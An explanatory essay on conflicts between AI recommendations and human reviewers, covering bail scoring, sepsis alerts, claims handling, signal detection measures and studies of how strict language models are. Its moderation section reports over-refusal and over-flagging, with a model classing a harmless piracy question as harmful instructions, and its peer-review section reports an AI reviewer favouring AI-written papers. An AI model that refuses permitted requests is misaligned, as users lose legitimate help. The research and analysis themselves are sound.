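# When AI Recommendations and Human Decision-Makers Disagree: Stricter Models, Trust and Overrides

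## What it means for an AI recommendation and a human reviewer to disagree

In AI-assisted decision-making, a model recommends what to do about a case and a person, the reviewer, makes the final decision. Institutions use this arrangement to decide on bail, loans, insurance claims, urgent care and online posts that may break a platform's rules. An override is a final decision that differs from the model's recommendation. Conflicts become frequent when the model is stricter than the reviewer, meaning that it requires less evidence to recommend the worse outcome for the person being judged, or applies the rule more broadly.

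Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes one such conflict, from a hospital in Henderson, Nevada. An elderly woman had arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure when the electronic system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The charge nurse told another nurse, Adam Hart, to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart refused because he had noticed a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys weren't keeping up, and he thought the fluid could end up in her lungs. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without increasing blood volume. This is Hart's account, and the hospital would not comment on the case, so it's hard to know whether the fluids would have harmed her.

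### Predictions, recommendations and decisions

Strictly speaking, Hart may not have disagreed with the AI. The sepsis flag was a prediction of how likely the woman was to have sepsis. The hospital's protocol turned that prediction into a recommendation to start fluids, and the doctor then made a decision. Hart could have accepted that she probably had sepsis and still refused, because he objected to the step from "probably sepsis" to "fluids now".

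*Nurses vs. AI*, a Becker's Hospital Review article citing the Wall Street Journal, describes a nurse who disputed the prediction itself. Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse in Sacramento, received an alert that a patient had sepsis. She was sure it was wrong because the algorithm wasn't taking the patient's leukemia into account, but hospital rules required a physician's approval to override it. The person closest to a case may therefore disagree with a recommendation without having the authority to override it.

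Kentucky's bail courts provide a nearly clean test of whether the distinction between prediction and recommendation matters. The state has scored defendants' risk since 1976. The version in force from March 2011 assigned points based on twelve yes-or-no questions, such as seven for a new charge while another case was pending and two for prior misdemeanour convictions. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Judges saw the category but not the score. In June 2011 the legislature added a recommendation to the existing categories that defendants at low or moderate risk be released without money bail.

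Adding recommendations to defendants' risk scores changed decisions, even though the scores themselves stayed the same. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, reports that lenient decisions rose by 50 percent for defendants just below the line between moderate and high risk, with no change just above it. Albright, the economist who did the analysis, puts the rise at 30 to 40 percent for marginal cases in the abstract of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*.

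Albright also places decision systems on a spectrum from no algorithmic information, to predictions alone, to predictions with recommendations, to rules that dictate the outcome. A judge who receives only a risk category has no recommendation to override. She can disagree with the category, or accept it and set bail anyway.

### Trust and reliance

Trust and reliance also differ, although people often use the words interchangeably. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, which later work still draws on, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is what the person then does. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it, because workload, time pressure and self-confidence also matter. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it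 on. Conversely, a nurse at Beebe's hospital could be certain that an alert was wrong and still have to follow the protocol. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2024) concludes that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance.

Some experimental evidence supports this. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), which concerns people who use language models for health information, cites earlier work that found that a task's complexity and uncertainty affect how far users rely on an AI system but not how much they trust it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 papers and argue that trust scores don't show whether people rely on the right advice. A survey in which reviewers report high trust in a model is therefore weak evidence about what they do when the model contradicts them.

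Counting how often reviewers and the model agree doesn't measure how much the advice influenced them either. A reviewer who rejects a claim after the model recommends rejection may have followed the advice, or might have rejected the claim anyway. Experimenters often try to separate the two by asking for a first answer, showing the advice, and then asking again. Of the 22 papers in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used this kind of stepwise design, and 20 used novices. Many real reviewers see the case and the recommendation together and never record a first answer, so those results may not apply directly to courts or claims departments.

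Schoeffer and colleagues sort final decisions into four groups: following a correct recommendation, following a wrong one (overreliance), overriding a correct one (underreliance) and overriding a wrong one. In their example, a model is right in 7 cases out of 10 and a reviewer follows it in 7. All ten decisions are correct if the reviewer overrides the model's three mistakes, but only four are correct if the reviewer overrides three correct recommendations instead. The override rate is 30 percent in both cases, so telling overreliance from underreliance requires some knowledge of which recommendations were right.

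### Facts, evidence and rules

Suppose an insurer's model recommends rejecting a claim for water damage and the reviewer wants to pay it. The disagreement might be about the facts. The model may assign a high probability to the pipe having leaked for months, while the reviewer has read the plumber's note and believes the pipe burst overnight. More information about the pipe could resolve this.

Alternatively, the AI and the reviewer might both put the chance of an old leak at 30 percent but differ about whether that is enough to reject the claim. They would then disagree about how bad it is to refuse an honest customer compared with paying for damage that the policy excludes, and a second plumber cannot answer that question.

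Or the AI and the reviewer might both treat the pipe as having dripped for two days and then burst, but differ on whether two days of dripping counts as "gradual damage" under the policy. This dispute is about what the rule means, so someone with authority over the wording has to resolve it. Until they do, there may be no fact about which side is wrong.

The insurer records all three conflicts the same way, as a recommendation to reject and a decision to pay. This makes it hard to learn from the overrides, because the sensible response differs in each case (getting better data, moving the cut-off, clarifying the rule).

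Research on reliance has concentrated on advice that is either correct or incorrect, which suits disputes about facts much better than disputes about rules. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) is closer to disputes about rules because it examines personal and moral advice, where there may be no single correct answer. It distinguishes advisors who reach the same decision as the person from advisors who share the person's value-based reasoning. It also cites earlier research finding that people scrutinise an AI system's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. Claims handling differs from moral advice, but the same thing could plausibly happen there. A reviewer and a model could agree to reject a hundred claims while interpreting a clause differently, and nobody would notice until the two interpretations led to different decisions on a claim.

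### Policy, practice and the model's criterion

In most organisations, a disagreement between the model and a reviewer involves three standards, which can all differ from one another. The first is the stated policy, the written rule that the organisation says it follows. The second is working practice, the standard that reviewers actually apply. The third is the model's criterion, the amount of evidence at which it switches to recommending the adverse outcome.

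For instance, imagine that an insurer's manual requires customers to file within 30 days of a loss. Reviewers routinely let a claim through a few days late if the customer was in hospital. The model recommends rejecting late claims, and also any claim whose date of loss it can't match to a document. Now take two claims:

- A customer leaves hospital and files on day 34. The manual and the model both point to rejection, and the reviewer pays.
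- A customer files on day 20 but has lost the receipt. The manual and working practice both point to payment, and the model recommends rejection.

In both cases, a reviewer overrides an adverse recommendation, but the override on day 34 breaks the written policy while the one on day 20 upholds it. A model can therefore be stricter than the reviewers without being stricter than the policy, or the reverse. When a model is stricter than either, the cause is largely its training data and where someone set its cut-off.

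Recommendations can also be more lenient than human decisions. In the months before Kentucky's 2011 law, 90 percent of cases scored low or moderate, and judges released defendants without money bail in only 32 percent of those cases. The legislature's recommendation was far more lenient than what judges had been doing. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms of this kind in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, although the tools clearly recommended less incarceration for a large share of defendants. This finding appears to conflict with Albright's, but the brief looked at incarceration overall, while Albright looked at money bail for defendants near one cut-off.

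The brief also found that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the tools. Working practice is an average across reviewers who differ, so a model stricter than the average reviewer may well be more lenient than some of them.

### Separating skill from strictness

When a model and a team of reviewers often disagree, asking which is better conflates two properties that signal detection theory separates. The theory describes a judge who sees noisy evidence and answers "yes" whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Discrimination ability is how well the judge's evidence separates true cases from false ones, and the criterion is where the threshold is set. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Signal Detection Theory*, accuracy depends on both, and the framework applies to medical tests and verdicts of guilt as well as to faint sounds or lights.

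The measures need two rates. The hit rate is the share of true breaches that a judge flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases that the judge flags. Then:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a rate into standard deviations on the normal curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. A larger d' means better discrimination. The judge is slow to flag when c is positive and quick to flag when it is negative. The literature calls a positive c "conservative", which can mislead, because a claims reviewer who is conservative in this sense is lenient towards claimants. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard methods. In their simple form, the formulas assume that the evidence for breaches and the evidence for sound cases follow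 normal curves of equal width.

Take an invented insurer with 1,000 claims, of which 100 breach the policy and 900 are sound.

| | Breaches flagged (of 100) | Sound claims flagged (of 900) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 80 | 45 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| Model | 92 | 126 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 2.49 | −0.16 |

For the reviewers, z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.05) is −1.645. Their difference, d', is about 2.49, and c, which is minus half their sum, is 0.40. The model's values are 1.405 and −1.080, which give the same d' but a c of −0.16. The equal d' means the model is as skilled as the reviewers, and the lower c means it is stricter.

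The next figures depend on the strong assumption that the reviewers and the model would rank all 1,000 claims in the same order of suspicion, and differ only in how far down the list they stop. The reviewers stop after 125 claims and the model after 218, so they conflict over the 93 in between. Of these, 12 are breaches and 81 are sound. A reviewer who overrode the model every time would be right in 87 percent of conflicts.

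How the model compares with the reviewers depends a lot on how rare breaches are. Anyone who watched those overrides would probably conclude that the model was poor, and overall the reviewers made 935 correct decisions to the model's 866. But if 500 of the 1,000 claims were breaches and every other rate stayed the same, the model would get 890 right and the reviewers 875. They would disagree on 105 claims, and overriding would be right in only 43 percent of them, although neither would have become any better or worse at judging claims of either kind.

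The 87 percent also doesn't show that the model's criterion is wrong. In the original example, overriding all 93 recommendations spares 81 sound claims and lets 12 breaches through. That is better than following them all unless a missed breach is more than 6.75 times as bad as a wrongly rejected claim. A small insurer might reasonably put the ratio at two, and someone screening for a dangerous disease might put it at fifty.

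The identical ranking is the least realistic assumption. If the model's and the reviewers' mistakes were unrelated instead, a sound claim that misled the model would be no more likely than any other sound claim to mislead the reviewers, and the same would hold for breaches. The same rates would then produce about 183 conflicts instead of 93. In roughly 45 of them, the reviewers would flag a claim that the model let pass. The reviewers would be right in about 69 percent of all conflicts.

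*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reports a different pattern from the invented insurer's in ten datasets, on subjects including skin lesions, colonoscopies, deepfakes, online reviews and rearrest. People and AI disagreed in about 33 percent of cases, made up of 21 percent in which the AI was right and 13 percent in which it was wrong (the figures are rounded). A person who overrode the AI at every disagreement would therefore have been wrong roughly six times in ten. The insurer example shows that reviewers can be right in most of their disagreements with a model that discriminates exactly as well as they do, but it doesn't show how often overrides succeed in general.

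Real systems with similar skill can also differ in strictness. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, studied how language models decide whether an action is warranted. On a benchmark about when to call a software tool, two models had nearly equal balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. One rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

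Dong and colleagues then shifted the criterion directly by adding a direction taken from a model's own internal activations. One model's rate of calling the tool rose from 37 to 55 percent, and its criterion, c, fell from 0.39 to −0.13. They also trained models to imitate their own shifted copies, which moved the criterion without a significant change in sensitivity. These decisions were about tools, not people, and a model's criterion on their test did not consistently predict its criterion elsewhere. Still, it seems that developers can adjust a model's strictness without making it more or less discerning.

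People's ability to tell cases apart can also change. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), analysts practised telling real images from AI-generated ones. Their d', which measures how well they told the two apart, rose by 0.36. Their criterion shifted slightly towards calling images AI-generated, but chance could explain that shift.

This analysis assumes an agreed count of true breaches. If the dispute is over what the policy means, "hit" and "false alarm" have no fixed meaning, and a broader reading of the rule would turn some of the model's 126 false alarms into hits. So d' and c are suited to disputes about how much evidence is enough, but they are of little use until someone has decided what counts as a breach.

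### Algorithm aversion and automation bias

People show algorithm aversion when they reject advice from an algorithm but would accept the same advice from a person. This tends to produce underreliance. Some experiments find the opposite preference, called algorithm appreciation.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion and disregard contrary information, even when that information is correct. It tends to produce overreliance, in which a person may act on a wrong prompt or miss a problem because the system gave no warning. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

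A count of overrides can't establish either label. The reviewer who rejects all 93 of the model's extra recommendations may be averse to algorithms, or may hold a more lenient criterion and would have rejected the same advice from a strict colleague. To demonstrate aversion, an experimenter has to give comparable people identical advice, tell some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a person, and compare how they respond.

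## Why a model ends up stricter than reviewers or the written policy

The invented insurer's model flagged 93 more claims than the reviewers did because its criterion was lower. In a real system, nobody may have chosen the criterion deliberately. A model can end up strict because of the questions people answered when they labelled its training data, the penalties its developers assigned to errors, how it interprets a written rule, or what it learned about social norms in training. Each of these can also make a model lenient, and language models that review scientific papers are often no harsher than people.

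### Labels that record facts instead of violations

Suppose a school bans high-sugar meals and wants a model to spot them in photographs. To get labelled examples, the developers could ask people whether each meal is high in sugar and treat every "yes" as a violation, or they could show people the rule and ask whether the meal breaks it. The two questions seem interchangeable because the rule depends only on sugar content.

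*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that people answer them differently. The researchers wrote four fictional rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a code for dogs in an apartment building and guidelines for comments on a forum. Each rule prohibited three features. For each rule, they took 2,000 images or snippets of text from existing datasets. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and twenty people labelled each item in each of two conditions.

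- In the descriptive condition, participants never saw the rule. They said whether each of the three features was present, and the researchers counted the item as a violation if a participant had reported any of them.
- In the normative condition, participants read the rule and said whether the item broke it. They then picked the features that justified their answer.

Descriptive labels produced more violations under all four rules. The gap averaged less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Those averages include many easy cases, such as a man in a suit. Among meals with at least 20 percent disagreement in the descriptive labels for sugar or other features, 63 percent received significantly different verdicts in the two conditions.

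"High skin exposure" means something different in an office than at a party, so the researchers tested whether missing context explained the gap. They told a third group the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, but still didn't show them the rule. The gap between this group's answers and the normative ones remained. Rewording the question to ask about compliance instead of violation made no significant difference either.

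Some of the gap could arise because any one of three features is enough for a violation. If a borderline item has a 10 percent chance of a "yes" on each feature, and the answers are independent, it has a 27 percent chance of at least one "yes". At 5 percent per feature, that chance is 14 percent. So a small change in how readily people report a feature can cause a large change in the number of violations. But this doesn't explain why participants reported 11 of the 12 features more often when they didn't know that a judgment depended on the answer.

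Balagopalan and colleagues then trained image and text classifiers on either descriptive or normative labels and tested both against new normative labels. Those trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and raised more false alarms under every rule. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from adding 20 to 40 percent noise to the training labels or discarding 50 to 95 percent of the data. For forum comments, switching to normative labels improved accuracy by 5.5 percent, compared with 2.1 percent for switching to a larger model.

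A "false alarm" here is something the classifier flagged that people, asked about the rule, would have let pass. The person who wrote the meal policy might not accept that definition. She could argue that the descriptive labellers applied her wording and the normative labellers applied it too leniently, in which case the classifier is stricter than working practice but faithful to the written policy. Balagopalan and colleagues take the normative labels as the target because the systems they have in mind are supposed to reproduce human judgments. That seems reasonable for a moderation tool, but less obviously right for an organisation that bought the model because it thought its reviewers were too lenient.

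It's also unclear how far the result extends beyond the experiment, which used short, made-up rules and online workers as labellers. Zewe reports in *Study*, an MIT News article, that the team wanted to repeat the work with experts such as doctors or lawyers. The researchers strongly suspect that developers routinely train rule-enforcing systems on factual labels, but they could name only a few examples because developers rarely disclose how they collect labels. Zewe mentions a possible remedy, which is to train a model on factual labels and then on a small number of normative ones.

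### The cost of each kind of error

The participants who knew the rule judged borderline items leniently. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest, though they did not test it, that this is because a wrong verdict may harm someone, while a wrong answer about sugar only misdescribes a meal. A short derivation shows how strictness depends on how serious people think each kind of error is.

Let p be the probability that a claim breaches the policy. Rejecting the claim is a mistake only if it is sound, so the expected cost of rejecting it is (1 − p) × C(false alarm). Paying is a mistake only if the claim is a breach, so the expected cost of paying is p × C(miss). Assuming that correct decisions cost nothing, flagging the claim is cheaper when

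(1 − p) × C(false alarm) < p × C(miss)

Adding p × C(false alarm) to both sides and dividing gives the rule:

flag when p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the cut-off is 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.5. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off falls to 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, the cut-off rises to 0.8.

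Now take ten claims that each have a 30 percent chance of being a breach. A model with a cut-off of 0.2 recommends rejecting all ten. A reviewer who thinks the two errors equally bad pays all ten, and on average she is right about seven of them. But if a miss really does cost four times as much, her three misses cost 12 units and the model's seven false alarms would have cost 7. (The break-even ratio of 6.75 in the earlier insurer example comes from the same inequality.)

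The cut-off depends on whose losses the formula counts. The insurer pays for a missed breach, while the customer bears most of the harm of a wrongful rejection. An insurer that counts only its own losses will therefore set a lower cut-off than one that also counts the customer's. A reviewer who has to phone the customer may take the customer's losses into account without being told to.

Having a reviewer can also lead a designer to set a lower cut-off. The designer may reason that the reviewer will catch any false alarm, so it will take only a few minutes of her time. If that makes a false alarm a quarter as bad as a miss, the cut-off is again 0.2. This reasoning is sound as long as reviewers do catch the false alarms. If they start to follow the model's recommendations, false alarms will harm customers in full, even though the designer chose the cut-off assuming that reviewers would prevent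 this harm.

Organisations sometimes make a tool stricter on purpose, but developers can also do it by accident. Breaches are rare, so a developer might train the model on a sample in which half the claims are breaches, to give it enough examples. Suppose that 10 percent of real claims are breaches. The odds of a breach are then 1 to 9 in reality and 1 to 1 in the sample, so unless someone corrects for this, an otherwise accurate model will overstate the odds for every claim ninefold. A claim with a true breach probability of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4, will get odds of 9 to 4 and a score of about 0.69. A seemingly neutral cut-off of 0.5 will flag every claim with a true probability above 0.1, which makes sense only if missing a breach is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

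The formula also fits Balagopalan and colleagues' hypothesis. People who label facts may treat both kinds of error as equally bad and say "yes" when they are more than 50 percent sure. If they regard a wrongful accusation as twice as bad as a missed violation, they will say "yes" only when they are more than about 67 percent sure.

### Literal readings of the rule

A model that is given the written rule directly, as language models often are, needs no labels for that rule and may have no numerical cut-off. It can still depart from working practice by ignoring factors that experienced reviewers consider but the rule leaves out.

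Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, tested this by repeating an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. Each judge had decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The case was based on a real one at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025). The experimenters varied whether the materials portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. The sympathetic portrayal influenced the judges, but precedent did not. OpenAI's GPT-4o was influenced by precedent and not by the portrayal, and law students in the original experiment resembled GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting the model to behave more like a judge, but none worked.

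In *Silicon Formalism*, the same two researchers then gave GPT-5 an experiment that Klerman and Spamann had designed for 61 federal judges. Participants had to decide which state's law applied to a car accident. Some worked under a rule and others under a standard, a looser test that leaves the judge some discretion. A French summary, *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, explains that Wyoming's rule selects the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota's standard selects the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case, which the experimenters took to be the state where both parties lived. They also varied where the accident happened and which party seemed more sympathetic.

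*AI jako soudce*, an article on the study in the Czech magazine Computertrends, reports that GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in every case, while the judges did so in 52 percent. It also gives rates of 100 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, 92 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 79 for o4-mini, 75 for Llama 4 Maverick, and 50 for both GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout. So not all language models follow the law perfectly, although the two that did were among the newest in the comparison.

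The second experiment gives little support for reading the judges' 52 percent as mercy, since neither the judges nor GPT-5 favoured the more sympathetic party. Some judges may have used the discretion that a standard allows, in which case calling their decisions errors assumes what needs to be proved. Others may have got it wrong. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, mentions occasional factual and legal errors by the judges. It also describes sympathy in the war crimes case as an influence "at the margins".

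Neither experiment measured severity, and a literal decision is not necessarily a harsh one. A judge who responds to sympathy goes easier on an appealing defendant and harder on a repellent one. A model that ignores sympathy treats both the same way, so it will look strict beside her in the first case and lenient in the second.

In claims, too, a model that has only the manual can be stricter or more lenient than reviewers, because it lacks both their unwritten exceptions and their unwritten reasons for suspicion. The customer who left hospital and filed on day 34 does worse under a literal reading of the 30-day limit, because reviewers had been making an exception for people like him. Another customer might file on day 12 with every document in order, but the reviewer recognises the layout of the repair invoice from two earlier frauds and wants to investigate. The manual has no clause about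 invoice layouts, so a literal model would recommend payment.

Posner's explanation in the lecture is that models learn the "official story" of the law from published opinions, which present decisions as if the rules had dictated them and omit the judges' other motives. This seems plausible, and it would also apply to claims files or moderation logs in which reviewers cite a clause and leave out the real reason. But neither experiment tested where GPT-4o's or GPT-5's literalism came from.

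A literal reading also requires words with a reasonably settled meaning, which insurance policies don't always have. One US appeals judge consulted a language model on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". In *Not ready for the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) put 138 coverage disputes of this kind to 15 models and compared the answers with those of 1,338 people from an earlier survey. In 84 of the disputes, most people thought the customer was covered. One Llama model with 8 billion parameters answered "covered" in none of the disputes, and two smaller Llama models answered "covered" in all 138. The largest Llama model found coverage in 28 disputes before its makers trained it to follow instructions and in 59 afterwards. GPT-4 found coverage in 77, close to the human total.

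Rephrasing the question also changed the answers. The researchers asked each question in nine ways, for example "is John covered" and "is John not covered". The verdict stayed the same across all nine phrasings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a dispute. GPT-4 was steadier than most, giving the same verdict in at least eight of the nine phrasings for about half the disputes. These are old models, none designed to reason step by step before answering, and newer ones may well be more stable. Still, an insurer that deployed one of them could have made a lenient tool strict by editing its prompt.

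### Norms that a model brings with it

Where a rule is vague, a model has to fill the gap from what it has learned, which includes how people respond to wrongdoing. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) tested that knowledge in *Beyond Right and Wrong*. They collected 450 descriptions of everyday misconduct, such as a coworker taking credit for someone else's work, and asked 871 people in the United States what an observer would do in response and what the observer should do. The options included praise, doing nothing, gossip, confrontation and informing an authority. The observer could be a relative or close friend, a more distant acquaintance, or a stranger. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, then answered the same questions.

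People often expected inaction, choosing "do nothing" 22 percent of the time for relatives and close friends, 38 percent for acquaintances and 60 percent for strangers. All six models overpredicted sanctions. Open-weight models (those whose developers publish the trained parameters) overpredicted gossip among acquaintances by up to 66 percent. When the researchers asked what observers *should* do, the models moved from gossip towards open confrontation, while people still preferred restraint. The models matched people least well on strangers, although four of the six shifted towards "do nothing" there.

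For a company that wants a model to review claims or posts, the stranger is probably the relevant observer, because reviewers seldom know the person they are judging. But predicting that bystanders will punish someone is different from recommending punishment, and not all the models judged the conduct itself more harshly than people did. The open-weight models rated it as more wrong, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were close to the human ratings, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated it as less wrong. Rai and colleagues suggest that the models may predict so much punishment because their training text contains more outrage than ordinary life, because later training rewards decisive answers, or because safety policies favour condemnation. They didn't test any of these explanations.

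To test whether a clear policy overrides such habits, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) gave four models one narrow criterion at a time in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*. The appearance criterion covered offensive wording, except words that were mild, joking or quoted. The intention criterion covered the author's harmful purpose, and the demonstration criterion covered usable instructions for doing harm. The researchers applied all three to the same texts, so a model that followed each criterion would sometimes have to give the same text different verdicts under different criteria.

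The models were stricter than the policy when they applied the appearance criterion. On a dataset of online comments, they caught between 83 and 94 percent of violations, but they flagged so many exempt comments that their overall accuracy was only 57 to 63 percent. Under the intention criterion, on the same comments, GPT-5.2 found 33 percent of violations and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 25 percent. If an organisation's policy included both clauses, its moderator would therefore flag too much swearing and miss most malicious comments.

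The models also had trouble applying the criteria separately. For some texts in ToxicChat, a dataset of real conversations between users and AI systems, the intention and demonstration criteria required opposite verdicts. The four models got both verdicts right for only 6 to 17 percent of these texts. One user asked how to kill a person and get away with it. The question shows harmful intent but contains no instructions, yet Llama 3.1 flagged it under both criteria.

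These results depend on labels that Zhang and colleagues generated with GPT-4.1, which scored each text on six features. Fixed formulas then turned the scores into verdicts. On a sample of 200 texts, these verdicts matched the majority verdict of five human annotators 82 percent of the time for appearance, 84 percent for intention and 98 percent for demonstration. Some of the apparent excess under the appearance criterion could therefore be noise in the labels, but the main pattern held when the researchers varied the formulas' thresholds.

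A chat assistant can make the same mistake by refusing a request that its developer's policy allows, which researchers call over-refusal. Zhang and colleagues measured classifications, not refusals, but ToxicChat contains the sort of messages that assistants receive. On those messages, GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 tended to flag too much under the intention and demonstration criteria, while Gemini 2.5 Pro still missed violations. When one user asked which piracy sites to avoid, Llama 3.1 classed the question as providing instructions for harm, apparently because it mentioned piracy. An assistant that reacted this way would refuse a harmless request that its policy plainly permits.

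A refusal rate alone doesn't show how often that happens, just as an override rate doesn't show which overrides were right. Counting over-refusals requires deciding how the policy applies to each request, which raises the same problem as the insurer's "gradual damage" clause. The right answer also differs between businesses. Zhang and colleagues describe an adult platform that permits legal sexual content. A model that refused all sexual content would be stricter than that platform's policy but might match a school's.

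### Language models as paper reviewers

Peer review is a good place to look for counter-evidence, because conferences publish human ratings that researchers can set beside a model's. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, had three models rate 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine learning conference. A third of the papers had been rejected, a third accepted as posters and a third accepted as talks, which the conference calls orals. The researchers matched the groups by topic and removed any sign of the decision. The median ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10, were:

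| | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers (average per paper) | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 8 | 8 |

Gemini scored papers more generously than people did in every group, and gave 16 of the 100 rejected papers an 8. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 didn't differ significantly from people on rejected papers or posters, but were harsher on orals.

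Even that exception may be weak evidence of severity. Reviewers' ratings help determine which papers become orals, so the orals are partly the papers whose reviewers happened to be enthusiastic. A second panel of humans would probably rate them lower too. Orals also made up a third of the sample but under 2 percent of the submissions the researchers retrieved (224 of roughly 13,700). Gemini's generosity towards orals is harder to explain away, since a new reviewer would be expected to rate them lower than the original reviewers did.

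Other work mostly suggests that models are lenient. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) summarises several earlier studies as showing that language models' reviews are overly optimistic compared with human ones and give too much weight to writing quality.

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that an AI reviewer favoured AI-written papers and was harsh on some human-written ones. The study used one AI system to write papers and another to review them, alongside 100 papers by people. When the reviewing system compared two papers on the same topic, it scored the AI-written one higher in 66 percent of cases and the human one higher in 26 percent. Human readers didn't share this preference, which is more striking because the writing system had only predicted its experimental results, without running any experiments. The reviewer also kept giving low scores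 to certain human papers that discussed topics such as risk or fairness, even after several rounds of revision, although human readers considered those papers valuable.

Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to a preference for the style of AI-generated text and an aversion to critical statements. An average over all papers would have hidden the pattern. A claims model could in principle be similarly lenient with customers who write fluent letters and strict with those who volunteer awkward details, while rejecting the same overall share of claims as the reviewers.

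### What decides the direction

The same model can be strict on one kind of question and lenient on another. GPT-5.2 flagged too many comments for their wording and too few for their intent. Claude Opus 4.5 judged misconduct less harshly than people did but predicted more punishment for it. Dong and colleagues similarly found, in their work on tool calls, that a model's criterion on one test didn't consistently predict its criterion elsewhere. A vendor's general assurance that a model is cautious is therefore weak evidence of how it will handle water damage claims.

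A high cut-off can also hide inflated scores. Suppose that factual labels raise a claim's score from 0.30 to 0.45. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model still recommends payment. If the insurer later decides that a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off falls to about 0.33 and the model starts rejecting such claims, which it would still have paid with accurate scores. People may blame only the new cut-off, although the labels were already inflating the scores before it changed.

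For a model that learned from labelled cases, the best early clue to its strictness is the question the labellers were asked. If they recorded features without seeing the rule, Balagopalan and colleagues' results suggest that the model will be stricter than people who apply the rule, especially on borderline cases. If it learned from reviewers' past decisions instead, it should start out close to working practice, and the cut-off will be the main cause of any departure from it. The organisation can check the cut-off by working backwards through the formula. If the scores are accurate, a cut-off of 0.1 implies that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and someone in the organisation should be able to say whether they believe that.

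A language model that applies the written policy literally will look harsh to reviewers who mostly forgive late forms and missing receipts, and naive to reviewers who mostly act on hunches about fraud. Its results are harder to predict on the policy's vaguer clauses, where the wording of the prompt and the choice of model can matter more than the policy does. To find out, the insurer would have to run the model on its own past claims, clause by clause.

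## How to tell whether the model, the reviewers or the policy is out of line

The invented insurer's model and its reviewers agree on 907 of the 1,000 claims, or 90.7 percent. A model that paid every claim would agree with the reviewers on 87.5 percent, because they pay 875. A model that applied the policy perfectly would agree with them on only 93.5 percent, since it would catch the 20 breaches that they miss and pay the 45 sound claims that they reject. A model could reach 100 percent only by copying the reviewers' mistakes. Each conflict lowers the rate by the same amount whichever side misread the policy, so you can't tell from the rate which side did.

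Past decisions are an especially poor test of a model once reviewers have drifted from the stated policy. Suppose the reviewers began forgiving late claims from hospital patients three years ago. Scoring models against their decisions would count a model as wrong on every such claim if it applied the 30-day limit as written, and would favor a model that had learned the exception. If the drift was gradual, the older and newer decisions follow different standards, and no consistent model can match both.

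In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026) tried to estimate how common this problem is at Reddit, where they work. They gave an auditing language model a post, the relevant rules and a proposed decision, and asked whether the rules could justify that decision. In a sample with many contested cases, a moderation model and the human labels disagreed 6,760 times. The auditing model rated the moderation model's decision unjustifiable in only 19 percent of these disagreements. In about 6 percent of cases, the moderation model and the humans agreed on a decision that the auditing model rated as unsupported by the rules.

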